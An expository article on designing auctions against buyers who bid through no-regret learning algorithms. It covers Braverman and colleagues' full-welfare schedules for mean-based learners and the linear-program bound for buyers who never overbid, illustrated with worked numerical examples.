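# Choosing auction rules and contracts against a buyer or agent that learns

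## The repeated sale, the learning buyer and the benchmarks

Many sellers auction goods to the same buyer repeatedly, and online advertising is the standard example. A search engine or publisher sells the right to show an advertisement one page view at a time, and a single advertiser may bid thousands of times a day. Many advertisers leave the bidding to software that tries different bids, records what each one earned and gradually shifts towards those that earned the most. Such a procedure is a learning algorithm, and *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) began the study of how to sell to a buyer who relies on one.

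Their problem is one case of a wider one, in which one player, the optimiser, knows how the other learns and plans its own moves accordingly. The other player, the learner, chooses each move with an algorithm that uses past payoffs. The optimiser may be a seller, an employer who sets pay, or one of two players in a repeated game. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that a seller making a single sale to a single rational buyer can do no better than name one well-chosen price. When the buyer learns and the seller can change the rules from round to round, a single price may no longer be the best choice.

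Auctions with only one bidder are common. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) observe in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that a nontrivial fraction of auctions on advertising exchanges attract a single bidder. In these auctions, all of the seller's revenue depends on the reserve price, the lowest bid that can win. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a start-up that bids on searches for its own name. Search engines do not generally publish their formulas for reserve prices, so the start-up has to learn the reserve price by bidding. Bidding data from Microsoft's Bing look largely consistent with this kind of learning.

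### The model

The game has a horizon of T rounds. In each round the seller has one item, and the buyer's value for it is drawn independently from a distribution D. The possible values are v₁ < v₂ < … < vₘ, all between 0 and 1, and vᵢ has probability qᵢ. Both sides know D, but only the buyer sees the draw.

The seller offers a menu of bids. Each bid b on the menu carries two numbers in round t: the probability aₜ(b) that it wins the item, and the price pₜ(b) that the buyer pays for making it. A buyer with value v who bids b therefore earns

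v · aₜ(b) − pₜ(b).

The seller may change both numbers every round, and the buyer discovers them only after bidding. In the harder "bandit" setting, the buyer sees only the outcome of its own bid. In the easier "experts" setting, it also sees what every other bid would have brought. The results of Braverman and colleagues hold in both settings.

The seller's rules must meet three conditions. They must be monotone, so that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning or the price. The price pₜ(b) may not exceed aₜ(b) · b, so a buyer who bids no more than its value never loses money in expectation, though one who bids above its value can. Finally, the menu must always include a bid of zero, which wins nothing and costs nothing. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, uses a condition similar to this last one, called voluntary participation,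 and notes that most auction formats in use satisfy both voluntary participation and monotonicity.

A posted price p fits the model, since a buyer who bids p or more is certain to win and pays p, while a buyer who bids less loses and pays nothing. The same mathematics also describes a setting where, instead of one buyer whose value changes, there are m buyers with fixed values whom the seller cannot tell apart, and buyer i turns up in any given round with probability qᵢ.

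### Regret

Regret compares what a learner earned with what the best single option would have earned over the same rounds. If option i would have paid rᵢ(t) in round t, and the learner picked option I(t), then

regret = maxᵢ Σₜ rᵢ(t) − Σₜ r_I(t)(t).

An algorithm is no-regret if, on every possible sequence of payoffs, its expected regret over T rounds is o(T), meaning that regret per round becomes negligible as T grows. Because this must hold on every sequence, no algorithm without randomness qualifies. Hartline (2026) proves this in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. In each round, an adversary who can predict the learner's choice sets the payoff of that option to 0 and of all others to 1. The learner then earns nothing in T rounds, while some fixed option earns at least T/2.

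Randomizing makes the guarantee easy to achieve. The classic method, exponential weights, picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its total past payoff. For K options with payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret over T rounds is at most 2√(T ln K). With two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 167, less than 2% of the largest possible total payoff.

A buyer whose value changes needs a finer yardstick, because the right bid at a value of 1 is seldom the right bid at 1/4. Braverman and colleagues treat the value as a context, a piece of information that the learner sees before it chooses. The comparison is then with the best rule π that assigns one bid to each value:

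regret = max_π Σₜ r_π(v(t))(t) − Σₜ r_I(t)(t),

where every payoff is the one at that round's value v(t). The simplest way to keep this regret low is to run a separate copy of the algorithm for each value, so that a buyer with three possible values keeps three sets of accounts and consults the one that matches today's draw.

### Why past totals drive the choice

Low regret is a statement about how a learner has done. A seller who wants to plan ahead needs to know what the buyer will do next, and for that Braverman and colleagues introduced a further property. Write σᵢ(t) for the total that option i would have paid up to round t. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if, whenever

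σᵢ(t) < σⱼ(t) − γT

for some other option j, it picks option i in round t with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if this holds for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows. In words, it almost never picks an option whose total past payoff is clearly below that of another. With values as contexts the same condition applies value by value, using the total each bid would have brought had the buyer held that value throughout. Running a separate copy of a mean-based algorithm for each value preserves the property.

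Exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights, shows where the property comes from. Each option starts with a weight of 1. After every round the algorithm multiplies the weight by exp(ε × payoff), where ε is the learning rate, so the weight of option i is always exp(εσᵢ). Suppose there are two options, A and B, and A leads by L in total payoff. Then

Pr[B] = 1 / (1 + exp(εL)).

Only the lead L matters, not when A earned it or whether B has been the better option in every recent round.

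Suppose T = 10,000 and the learning rate is the usual ε = √(ln 2 / T), about 0.0083. If A leads B by 100 in total payoff, the algorithm still picks B about 30% of the time. At a lead of 500 that falls to 1.5%, and at 1,000 to about one round in 4,000. Now suppose A yields 1 and B yields 0 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, and afterwards A yields 0 and B yields 1/2. At round 2,000, B has been better for the last 1,000 rounds, but A still leads by 500 and the algorithm picks A 98.5% of the time. The odds become even only at round 3,000.

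Choosing B in all 10,000 rounds would have earned 4,500. The algorithm earns about 1,000 from A and then about 3,500 from B, less roughly 83 that it lost in the opening rounds while the totals were still close. It therefore has almost no regret, although it spent some 2,000 rounds on an option that paid nothing, because the 1,000 it gained over B at the start cancels the 1,000 it gave up later. An optimiser who controls the payoffs can use early gains to offset a later stretch of bad choices, so the learner's regret guarantee still holds despite the later loss.

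Exponential weights is mean-based for any number of options. It chooses an option that trails by more than γT with probability at most about exp(−εγT). Braverman and colleagues set γ = 2 ln(Tε)/(Tε), which allows for the one-round lag in the totals and keeps this probability below 1/(Tε), which is smaller than γ. For two options, γ is about 0.11 at 10,000 rounds and 0.016 at a million, so the property describes behavior only loosely over short horizons. The same appendix covers two other standard methods: Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest, and EXP3, the version of exponential weights for a buyer who sees only the outcome of its own bid.

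Mean-based and no-regret are different properties and should not be treated as interchangeable. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, construct a mean-based learner whose regret grows in proportion to T. In their example, two options alternate in giving a reward, so their total rewards never differ enough for the mean-based condition to apply, and the algorithm is free to choose the unrewarded option in every round. They also show that EXP3, with suitable settings, has both properties even when the learner does not know the horizon. Their definition replaces γT with a threshold γₜ · t that tightens as rounds pass. They prove that a learner that sees only its own outcomes cannot tighten γₜ faster than on the order of 1/√t, because it has to keep trying an option to be sure that the option is bad.

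### Welfare, Myerson revenue and Stackelberg value

How much should a seller hope for? The upper yardstick is welfare, the value of the item to whoever should get it. With one buyer that is the average value, Val(D) = E[v], and a seller who earns it takes the full surplus. The lower yardstick is the Myerson revenue, also known as the monopoly revenue, the most a seller can earn per round from a rational buyer in a one-shot auction:

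Mye(D) = maxₚ p · Pr[v ≥ p].

The example of Braverman and colleagues will serve throughout. The buyer has a low value of 1/4 half the time, and the two higher values, 1/2 and 1, each come up a quarter of the time. Welfare is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 1/2. The Myerson revenue is 1/4, and any of the three values will do as the price:

| Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's revenue per round | Buyer's surplus per round | Value lost to unsold items |
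|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The seller is indifferent between these prices, but the buyer prefers some to others. In every row, the seller fails to capture half of the welfare, either because the buyer keeps it or because the item goes unsold, and no single price avoids both losses.

The gap can be much wider than a factor of two. The example is a three-point relative of what economists call the equal-revenue distribution, in which values run from 1 up to some H and the chance of a value of at least p is 1/p. Every price then earns exactly 1, while welfare grows like ln H without limit. (Dividing every value by H brings the distribution back into the model's range and leaves the ratio alone.)

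For games in general the counterpart of the Myerson revenue is the Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, define it as the optimiser's best payoff when it commits to one strategy, possibly a random one, and the learner best-responds:

V = max over α and b of u(α, b), where b is a best response to α.

Here u is the optimiser's payoff. The Stackelberg value is never below what the optimiser gets in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side moves first, and is often above it. When the learner has private information, as the buyer does about its value for the item, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) uses the same formula, except that the best response is a rule mapping each piece of information to an action. In the repeated sale, a fixed strategy is a fixed auction, so the Stackelberg value is the Myerson revenue,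 as Hartline remarks.

### The floor and the ceiling

The seller can always earn the Myerson revenue against a no-regret buyer. Let p* be the best price in the one-shot sale, and suppose the seller posts a slightly lower price, p* − η, in every round. Because the price is fixed, the best rule in hindsight is to buy whenever the value exceeds the price, and each departure from this rule adds to the buyer's regret. A buyer with a value of p* or more forgoes at least η each time it fails to buy. Total regret is o(T), so the number of missed sales is at most o(T)/η, which is negligible per round. The seller therefore earns at least (p* − η) · Pr[v ≥ p*] · T − o(T). If η shrinks slowly enough as T grows, the seller earns Mye(D) · T − o(T).

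The small discount breaks ties. At a price of exactly 1/2, a buyer with value 1/2 is indifferent between buying and staying out, and the no-regret condition doesn't determine which it will do. At 0.49 the buyer strictly prefers to buy, and the seller in the example gives up only one cent per sale. Deng and colleagues extend the argument to any game in which the learner has no weakly dominated action (one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats). The optimiser mixes in a little of some other strategy to make the desired response strictly best, which guarantees it (V − ε)T − o(T) for any ε > 0. Neither argument assumes that the learner is mean-based.

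The ceiling comes from the bid of zero. Bidding zero in every round earns exactly nothing, whatever the seller does, so a no-regret buyer must finish with a total payoff of at least −o(T). That payoff is the value of the items it received minus the money it paid. Hence, in expectation,

total payments ≤ value of items received + o(T) ≤ Val(D) · T + o(T).

In the running example, over 10,000 rounds, the seller is guaranteed about 2,500 and can never get much more than 5,000. The proof limits only the total, so the buyer may overpay in many rounds if it has gained enough in others.

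### Commitment, and buyers who look ahead

In economics, commitment usually means a public promise that the other side believes. A seller who can make such a promise can do very well against a buyer who plans ahead. In the crudest scheme, which Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018) describe in *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior*, the seller demands a fee before the first round that is just below the buyer's expected surplus from all T items, then gives every item free to a buyer who has paid. In the running example with 10,000 rounds, the fee would be just under 5,000. A rational buyer who cares only about averages accepts, since refusing leaves it with nothing. But the buyer has to understand the mechanism completely and believe both that the relationship will last and that the seller will keep its word. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that advertisers trust ad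 exchanges that much.

A learner needs none of these beliefs, because it ignores the seller's announcements and responds to the payoffs it has seen. Commitment here only means that the seller picks a plan and carries it out, and the buyer never has to hear of it. The seller must still know something about the buyer. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, assume only that the seller knows which general property the buyers' learning satisfies, not the exact algorithm. Durmann and Kleber point out that the buyer can also be seen as the party that commits, since it installs an algorithm and the seller then picks the best reply to it.

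An oblivious plan fixes every round's menu before the first round, while an adaptive plan may react to what the learner does. In the strongest form of adaptive plan, the seller sets the menu after seeing the probabilities with which the buyer is about to bid. Braverman and colleagues take the harder case for each result. They show what a seller can earn using only oblivious plans, and they prove that their upper limits on earnings hold even for adaptive ones.

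A rational buyer who knew the seller's oblivious plan would choose the best bid in each round separately, because its bids could not affect later menus. The seller would then earn at most the Myerson revenue in each round. An oblivious plan can earn more only from a buyer who does not know which menu is in force and judges bids by their past total payoffs. Under an adaptive plan, the seller might have acted differently if the buyer had bid differently. Ordinary regret ignores this and treats the seller's past actions as fixed. Agrawal and colleagues contrast it with policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by bidding differently, including the effect of the seller's reactions.

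An older line of research reverses the roles. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the seller does not know D and has to learn what to charge. It announces its pricing algorithm to a buyer, who studies the algorithm and plans over all T rounds. If the buyer's value is fixed at v and the seller uses an ordinary no-regret algorithm, a buyer who accepts every price up to v will soon face prices close to v. The buyer can do better by rejecting every price above some tiny amount. Higher prices then earn nothing, so the algorithm lowers its price to about that amount, and the better it learns, the faster it does so. The seller still has no regret in the technical sense, because the tiny price was the best one given those refusals.

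Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss against T times the Myerson revenue, which is the amount a seller can guarantee against a no-regret buyer. How small the seller can keep this loss depends on the buyer's patience. If the buyer gives a payoff in round t the weight γₜ ≤ 1, its effective horizon is the sum of these weights. For any pricing algorithm, there is a value distribution on which the seller loses at least one twelfth of the effective horizon, or T/12 if the buyer gives every round a weight of 1. An impatient buyer will not keep refusing long enough to bring the price down. For a buyer with a fixed value and geometric discounting, a simple rule that starts at a price of 1 and cuts it slightly after every refusal keeps the loss to the order of the effective horizon times √T.

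The upfront fee also depends on the buyer drawing a fresh value each day. The sum of many independent draws is nearly certain, so the seller knows what the whole series is worth to the buyer. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, note that this reasoning fails if the buyer keeps one private value throughout. Earlier work predicts that if the seller also cannot commit to future prices, revenue will be well below what a constant price would earn. In one equilibrium, when the buyer is patient enough and values near zero are possible, the seller gives the item away every day.

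## Charging a mean-based buyer its full value

In the running example, the seller can be sure of earning 1/4 per round and can never average more than about 1/2. Braverman and colleagues prove that against a mean-based buyer, the seller can get as close to 1/2 as it likes. They first present a much simpler auction that earns more than 1/4.

### Free for half the time, then expensive

The seller must allow a bid of 0, and the only other bid it accepts is 1, which always wins the item. The item is free in the first T/2 rounds and costs 1 in every later round.

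At each value, a mean-based buyer bids 1 as long as that bid's running total is clearly above zero, the total for staying out. At a value of 1, the total rises by 1 in each free round, reaches T/2 halfway through, and then stays there because buying an item worth 1 at a price of 1 brings no gain or loss. At a value of 1/2, it rises to T/4 and then falls by 1/2 per round, reaching zero only in the last round. At a value of 1/4, it rises to T/8 and then falls by 3/4 per round. It reaches zero after T/6 rounds of falling, so the buyer stops bidding at this value at round 2T/3.

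| Value | Probability | Total at half-time | Change per round after that | Stops buying | Expected payments | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | T/8 | −3/4 | at 2T/3 | T/12 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | T/4 | −1/2 | never | T/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | T/2 | 0 | never | T/8 | T/8 |

From T/2 to 2T/3, the buyer pays 1 in every round, for a total of T/6. In the last T/3 rounds, it pays 1 only when its value is 1/2 or 1, which happens half the time, so it pays another T/6. Total revenue is T/3, compared with T/4 from the best fixed price, or about 3,333 compared with 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

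A fixed price of 1/2 earns the seller T/4 and leaves the buyer a surplus of T/8. The two-phase auction leaves the buyer the same surplus, so the seller's extra T/12 comes entirely from selling items that would otherwise have gone unsold. If the seller would otherwise have charged 1, which also earns T/4, the buyer is better off under the two-phase auction. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether exploitable learning can benefit the buyer in general.

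Real algorithms don't switch bids as cleanly as in the table. One example is exponential weights with a separate copy for each value and the earlier learning rate of 0.0083. As the lead of bidding 1 shrinks towards the end, the copy for value 1/2 increasingly bids 0, and the seller loses about 165 sales over 10,000 rounds. The copy for value 1/4 stops buying too early in some rounds, but it offsets those lost sales by buying for a while after it should have stopped. Revenue is roughly 3,170, still well above 2,500.

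### Staggering the options

The two-phase auction's revenue falls short of full welfare for two reasons. The buyer keeps T/8 from the rounds in which its value is 1, and items worth T/24 go unsold after it gives up on the option in rounds where its value is 1/4. The general auction closes both gaps by offering many options instead of one. Each option is free at first and then expensive, and the seller times them so that a new option becomes attractive before the buyer gives up on the old one.

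Every option carries a bid of 1, so the seller may charge up to 1 for any of them, and they differ only in their timing. Let ε be the share of welfare that the seller is willing to forgo. Two numbers between 0 and 1 set the schedule: ρ, the share of an option's active life during which it costs 1, and δ, which fixes how much later each option opens than the one before. Option j then goes through three stretches:

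| Stretch | Number of rounds | Buyer gets the item | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | (1 − (1 − δ)^(j−1)) · T | no | 0 |
| Free | (1 − δ)^(j−1) · (1 − ρ) · T | yes | 0 |
| Fully priced | (1 − δ)^(j−1) · ρ · T | yes | 1 |

The number of options, apart from the compulsory bid of zero, is

n = log(ε/2) / log(1 − δ), rounded up.

A seller who knows nothing about the distribution sets ρ = 1 − ε/2 and δ = ε/2. At any moment, the buyer gets the item at least as often and pays at least as much with an option that opened earlier as with one that opened later. The menu is therefore monotone if earlier options count as higher bids.

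With ε = 0.2, the settings are ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, and the formula gives 21.9, which rounds up to 22 options. Each option starts to charge in the same round that the next one opens, so exactly one option on the menu is free until about round 9,015 of 10,000. The last two columns below show how many rounds a buyer pays 1 at each stage if its value stays the same throughout and it always picks the option with the highest total.

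| Option | Opens at round | Starts to charge at round | Paid rounds at value 1/4 | Paid rounds at value 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 225 | 450 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 2,710 | 203 | 405 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 22 | 8,906 | 9,015 | 36 | 109 |
| All 22 | | | 2,263 | 4,562 |

The buyer with a value of 1/2 has a total of 500 from option 1 after 1,000 free rounds. Option 1 then starts to cost 1, and option 2 opens free with a total of zero. Each further round lowers option 1's total by 1/2 and raises option 2's by 1/2, so the gap closes after 500 rounds, at round 1,500, with both totals at 250. During those 500 rounds, the buyer pays 1 each time for an item worth 1/2 to it, even though option 2 is free. It then switches to option 2, which stays free for another 400 rounds and reaches a total of 450 by round 1,900. At that point option 2 starts to charge,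 option 3 opens, and the pattern repeats on a slightly smaller scale.

The gap closes at a speed of 1 whatever the buyer's value. Both options deliver the item, so their payoffs differ only by the price. The size of the gap, however, is proportional to the value, since it is the value times the length of the free stretch. A buyer of value v therefore pays 1 for about

0.1 · v · 0.9^(j−1) · T

rounds at stage j. Summed over 22 stages, this is v · (1 − 0.9²²) · T, or roughly 0.9 · v · T. The last stage runs somewhat longer than the formula gives, because no new option opens and the buyer keeps paying until its credit with option 22 is gone. The seller never learns v and charges everyone the same price of 1. The buyer's value determines how long it goes on paying.

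If the buyer's value is above 0.9, no later option ever overtakes the first, so a buyer of value 1 stays with option 1 throughout and pays 9,000 in 10,000 rounds. With the three values in the running example's proportions, the seller collects about 0.45 · T, which is 90% of welfare and more than the 80% guaranteed by the theorem for this ε. At the two lower values, the buyer ends with no net gain, and the seller misses out only on roughly the last tenth of the items, which go unsold once option 22's credit runs out.

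### Why every mean-based learner pays

To prove the revenue bound, it is enough to count rounds in which the buyer almost certainly pays 1. The other rounds cannot reduce the seller's revenue because no price is ever negative.

Let Aⱼ be the round in which option j starts to charge. Braverman and colleagues show that for a stretch of

δ · min(v, ρ) · (1 − δ)^(j−1) · T − γT

rounds from Aⱼ onwards, option j leads every later option by more than γT. The calculation is the one just made for the value of 1/2, cut short by γT so that the lead is still clear at the end. By the mean-based property, the buyer picks any given later option with probability at most γ, and the same goes for staying out. With probability at least 1 − nγ it therefore picks option j or an earlier one, and all of these cost 1. Which of them it picks makes no difference to the seller.

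Adding up the stages gives expected payments, at value v, of at least

(1 − nγ) · [min(v, ρ) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) − nγ] · T.

As T grows, n stays fixed and γ shrinks to zero, so the terms with nγ vanish. The choice of n makes (1 − δ)ⁿ at most ε/2, so stopping after finitely many options costs the seller at most a share ε/2. Replacing v by min(v, ρ) costs at most another ε/2. The seller is left with at least (1 − ε/2)² · v · T, which is more than (1 − ε) · v · T. Averaging over the values proves the theorem that, for any constant ε > 0, the seller earns at least (1 − ε) · Val(D) · T − o(T).

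The probabilities q₁, …, qₘ enter only in that last averaging step. The payments at each value total close to that value times T, so the same schedule earns nearly the full welfare on average under any distribution. By contrast, a seller has to know D to set the fixed price that earns the Myerson revenue. Cai and colleagues, who extend the theorem to several buyers, call even the single-buyer auction surprising, because the seller gives the buyer the item in every round and still charges the full value without knowing what it is.

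Knowing D does let the seller use fewer options. It can then set ρ = min(vₘ, 1 − ε/2) and δ = (1 − ρ)/(1 − v₁), where v₁ and vₘ are the lowest and highest values. In the running example, δ rises from 0.1 to 0.133, and the seller needs 17 options instead of 22. Option 1 still starts charging at 0.1 · T, but option 2 now opens only at 0.133 · T. Between those times no option is free, and a buyer of value 1/4 uses up its credit with option 1 in the same round that option 2 opens. The formula for δ therefore gives the longest wait between options that the credit of a buyer with the lowest value can cover.

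A seller who wants a larger share of welfare has to offer a longer menu. If the seller doesn't know D, ε = 0.1 takes 59 options and ε = 0.02 takes 459. According to *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers*, by Deng, Schneider and Sivan, any plan fixed in advance that comes within order εT of full welfare under an unknown distribution needs at least order 1/ε options. The number of options in the auction of Braverman and colleagues grows faster than that only by a logarithmic factor, so the menu could not be much shorter. Deng, Schneider and Sivan also design a schedule for values that follow no distribution at all.

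An auction with a long menu needs many rounds to work well. For a buyer of value 1/4, option 22 leads staying out by only 27 when it starts to charge, and exponential weights barely reacts to a lead that small. The proven revenue guarantee also needs many rounds. For exponential weights choosing among 22 options and the zero bid, nγ is about 0.19 at a million rounds, which is enough to push the guaranteed revenue in the running example below the one-shot 1/4, though actual revenue may well be higher. At 100 million rounds, nγ falls to about 0.024 and the guarantee rises to about 0.39 per round. (Both figures leave out a further loss of precision because each value's copy of the algorithm sees only some of the rounds.) The two-phase auction works over much shorter horizons because its one option builds up a lead of thousands.

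### What the auction relies on

The seller needs a buyer that will consider bids above its value. Every option carries a bid of 1, and the seller may charge 1 only because the buyer has bid that much. If the buyer in the running example ruled out all bids above its value, it would use the options only when its value is 1, and the 22-option schedule would earn 0.225 per round, less than the best fixed price. A sensible buyer may well rule out such bids from the start, because there is never a reason to bid above one's value in the usual advertising auctions. Braverman and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that an auction like theirs would arise in practice, and Cai and colleagues call it fairly impractical.

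The schedule also exploits the equal weight the learner gives to old and new payoffs. Hartline traces the weakness of mean-based learners to their reliance on stale cumulative averages. A buyer of value 1/2 that judged each option only by its last 100 rounds would leave option 1 after about 33 paid rounds instead of 500, and would pay around 750 over the whole schedule instead of 4,560. But a learner that always forgets everything older than 100 rounds cannot detect small, lasting differences between options, so its regret per round no longer shrinks to zero as T grows.

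A buyer that knew the schedule could do better still by switching from one free option to the next, collecting about 9,000 of the 10,000 items and paying nothing. This seller delivers items first instead of charging an upfront fee, so its revenue depends on a learner that keeps paying afterwards.

Finally, the auction depends on a limit of the regret guarantee, which compares the buyer's surplus only with what it would have earned by making the same choice in every round. At a value of 1/2, the buyer finishes the 22-option schedule with a surplus of about zero. Had it chosen option 1 in all 10,000 rounds, it would have received items worth 5,000 and paid 9,000. Choosing any other option throughout would also have lost money. The best fixed choice in hindsight is therefore to stay out, which earns zero, so by the usual measure the buyer's regret is about zero.

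Yet the same buyer would do much better by bidding as it does when its value is 1/4. A buyer that always had a value of 1/2 but bid as if it were 1/4 would receive about 9,050 items, worth about 4,525 to it, and pay about 2,260. In the two-phase auction, stopping at round 2T/3 would similarly leave the buyer with T/6 instead of nothing. Ordinary regret doesn't include this comparison, because its benchmark assigns one fixed bid to each value and the buyer's bids at 1/4 change over time. Braverman and colleagues therefore propose a learner that also has no regret relative to its own behavior at lower values.

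### The objection that such a buyer is irrational

Braverman and colleagues consider the objection that no buyer would keep paying more than its value, or pay at all when it could safely get the item for less. They agree that a more thoughtful learner can do better, but they think it misleading to say that the buyer should obviously stop, since that is obvious only to someone who has seen the schedule. The buyer has seen a long run of free items followed by some expensive ones, and it cannot know that the high prices are "the new norm and not an anomaly". If they are an anomaly, leaving is a mistake, and a serious one in the bandit setting, because a buyer that abandons an option no longer sees when the option becomes free again.

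The reply is convincing as a defense of the algorithm. A no-regret guarantee has to hold on every sequence of payoffs, including those in which the option that used to do best does well again, and Hartline notes that a learner that adjusts faster is also more easily misled by noise. The reply is weaker as a prediction about advertisers, especially in the experts setting. There the buyer with value 1/2 pays 1 for option 1 while seeing that option 2 is free, 500 times in a row, and a person who looked at those records would probably step in.

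That person would have to look at figures other than the buyer's total surplus, which is never negative at any value. At a value of 1/2, the total surplus is 500 at round 1,000, 250 at round 1,500, 450 at round 1,900 and 225 at round 2,350, and it falls to zero only near the end. An advertiser who periodically checks whether the campaign has paid for itself so far will find each time that it has.

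Braverman and colleagues argue that their result matters in practice because most standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. The Bing study does not show whether real bidders use such algorithms because, as Cai and colleagues point out, it does not identify which algorithm produced the bids.

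## Lowering reserve prices over time when the buyer never overbids

The schedules that capture full welfare need a buyer that will bid 1 for an item worth 1/4 to it. In the auctions that advertisers usually meet, a buyer has no reason to do this. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so a buyer that bids more than its value v loses money whenever it wins. In a second-price auction, raising the bid above v changes the outcome only when the price to beat is above v, and then the buyer wins at a loss. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, a buyer that bids above v pays more than the item is worth to it even if it wins. Cai and colleagues also include the generalized first-price and second-price auctions, which sell several advertising slots at once. In all these formats, overbidding is "dominated", meaning that some other bid does at least as well whatever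 happens, and sometimes better.

A buyer can therefore restrict its learning to bids no higher than its value. Braverman and colleagues note that even without this restriction, an ordinary no-regret or mean-based learner soon stops overbidding where overbidding is strictly worse.

A buyer that never overbids never pays more than an item is worth to it, so the seller can't lure it with free items and then recover the buyer's gain by overcharging. But the seller can still get the buyer to pay more than it needs to.

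### One price cut in the running example

Suppose the seller accepts bids of 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and winners pay their bids. A bid of 1/2 always wins. A bid of 1/4 loses for the first T/3 rounds and wins from then on.

At a value of 1/4, the buyer bids 1/4 and gets the item in the last two thirds of the rounds. At a value of 1/2, it bids 1/2 until T/3. Neither bid has earned it anything by then, so it switches as soon as the lower bid starts to bring a profit. (Some of these choices are ties, which the seller breaks with a small discount, as with a fixed price.)

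When the buyer's value is 1, a bid of 1/2 earns 1/2 per round from the start, for a total of t/2 by round t. A bid of 1/4 earns 3/4 per round, but only after round T/3, for a total of 3/4 · (t − T/3). The second total does not reach the first until t = T, so the buyer bids 1/2 to the end.

| Value | Probability | Share of items received | Average price per item | Expected payments | Expected surplus |
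|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | T/12 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | T/12 | T/24 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | T/8 | T/8 |

Revenue is 7T/24, more than the T/4 from the best fixed price and less than the T/3 from the two-phase auction. Over 10,000 rounds, these revenues are about 2,917, 2,500 and 3,333, respectively. The buyer's surplus is T/6, more than at a fixed price of 1/2 and less than at a fixed price of 1/4.

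The extra T/24 comes entirely from the rounds after T/3 in which the value is 1. In about 1,667 of 10,000 rounds, this happens and the buyer pays 1/2 for an item it could have bought for 1/4. The buyer still has no regret, because bidding 1/4 in every round would have earned it the same average of 1/2 per round.

### The linear program

Braverman and colleagues show that the most a seller can earn from a never-overbidding, mean-based buyer is the solution of a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

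maximize Σᵢ qᵢ · (vᵢxᵢ − uᵢ)

subject to uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ) · xⱼ for all i > j,

and uᵢ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for all i.

The values vᵢ and their probabilities qᵢ are given, and the seller's plan determines xᵢ and uᵢ. When the value is vᵢ, the buyer gets the item with average probability xᵢ and earns an average surplus of uᵢ. The buyer therefore gets vᵢxᵢ in value on average and pays vᵢxᵢ − uᵢ. The objective is the seller's revenue per round.

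The first constraint resembles the condition for a truthful auction, in which no buyer gains by pretending to have another value. A buyer with value vᵢ who posed as vⱼ would receive xⱼ and pay vⱼxⱼ − uⱼ. Truthfulness therefore requires

uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ) · xⱼ + uⱼ.

The program leaves out the last term, uⱼ. A rational buyer could copy its own behavior at the lower value, including any well-timed switch to a lower bid. A no-regret learner compares itself only with a fixed bid, and the seller can charge vⱼ whenever the fixed bid vⱼ wins. In the example, a buyer with value 1 who copied the behavior at value 1/2 would get the same items at an average price of 1/3, for a surplus of 2/3, while the learner gets a surplus of 1/2.

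With the example's numbers, the constraints on surplus are

u₂ ≥ x₁/4, u₃ ≥ 3x₁/4, u₃ ≥ x₂/2.

Nothing limits x₃, so it equals 1, and each surplus should be as small as the constraints allow. As long as 3x₁/4 is no larger than x₂/2, revenue works out at 1/4 + x₁/16, because whatever the seller gains by raising x₂ it gives back through u₃. It pays to raise x₁ until the two bounds on u₃ meet at x₂ = 1, which happens at x₁ = 2/3. Beyond that point revenue is 3/8 − x₁/8 and falls. The solution is therefore

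x = (2/3, 1, 1), u = (0, 1/6, 1/2),

and revenue is 1/2 · 1/6 + 1/4 · (1/2 − 1/6) + 1/4 · (1 − 1/2) = 7/24. If we restore the missing term, u₃ must be at least x₂/2 + x₁/4, and revenue is 1/4 however the seller chooses x₁ and x₂, provided that x₁ ≤ x₂.

Under the same formulas, a seller who cuts the reserve at T/4 or T/2 earns 9/32 (about 0.281) per round, compared with 0.292 for a cut at T/3.

### Why no schedule earns more

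The upper bound holds for any no-regret buyer that never overbids, even if the seller adapts its rules to the buyer's behavior. Because a buyer with value vᵢ has no regret, it earns at least as much as it would have by bidding any lower value vⱼ in every round. With that fixed bid, it would never have paid more than vⱼ per item, so it would have earned at least (vᵢ − vⱼ) · yⱼ per round, where yⱼ is the average probability that a bid of vⱼ wins.

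It remains to compare yⱼ with xⱼ. When the buyer's value is vⱼ, it never bids more than vⱼ, and under monotone rules a lower bid never wins more often. Hence xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, and uᵢ is at least (vᵢ − vⱼ) · xⱼ apart from a term that vanishes as T grows. Every plan thus satisfies the program's constraints in the limit. (If vⱼ itself is not on the menu, the same argument works with the highest available bid below it.)

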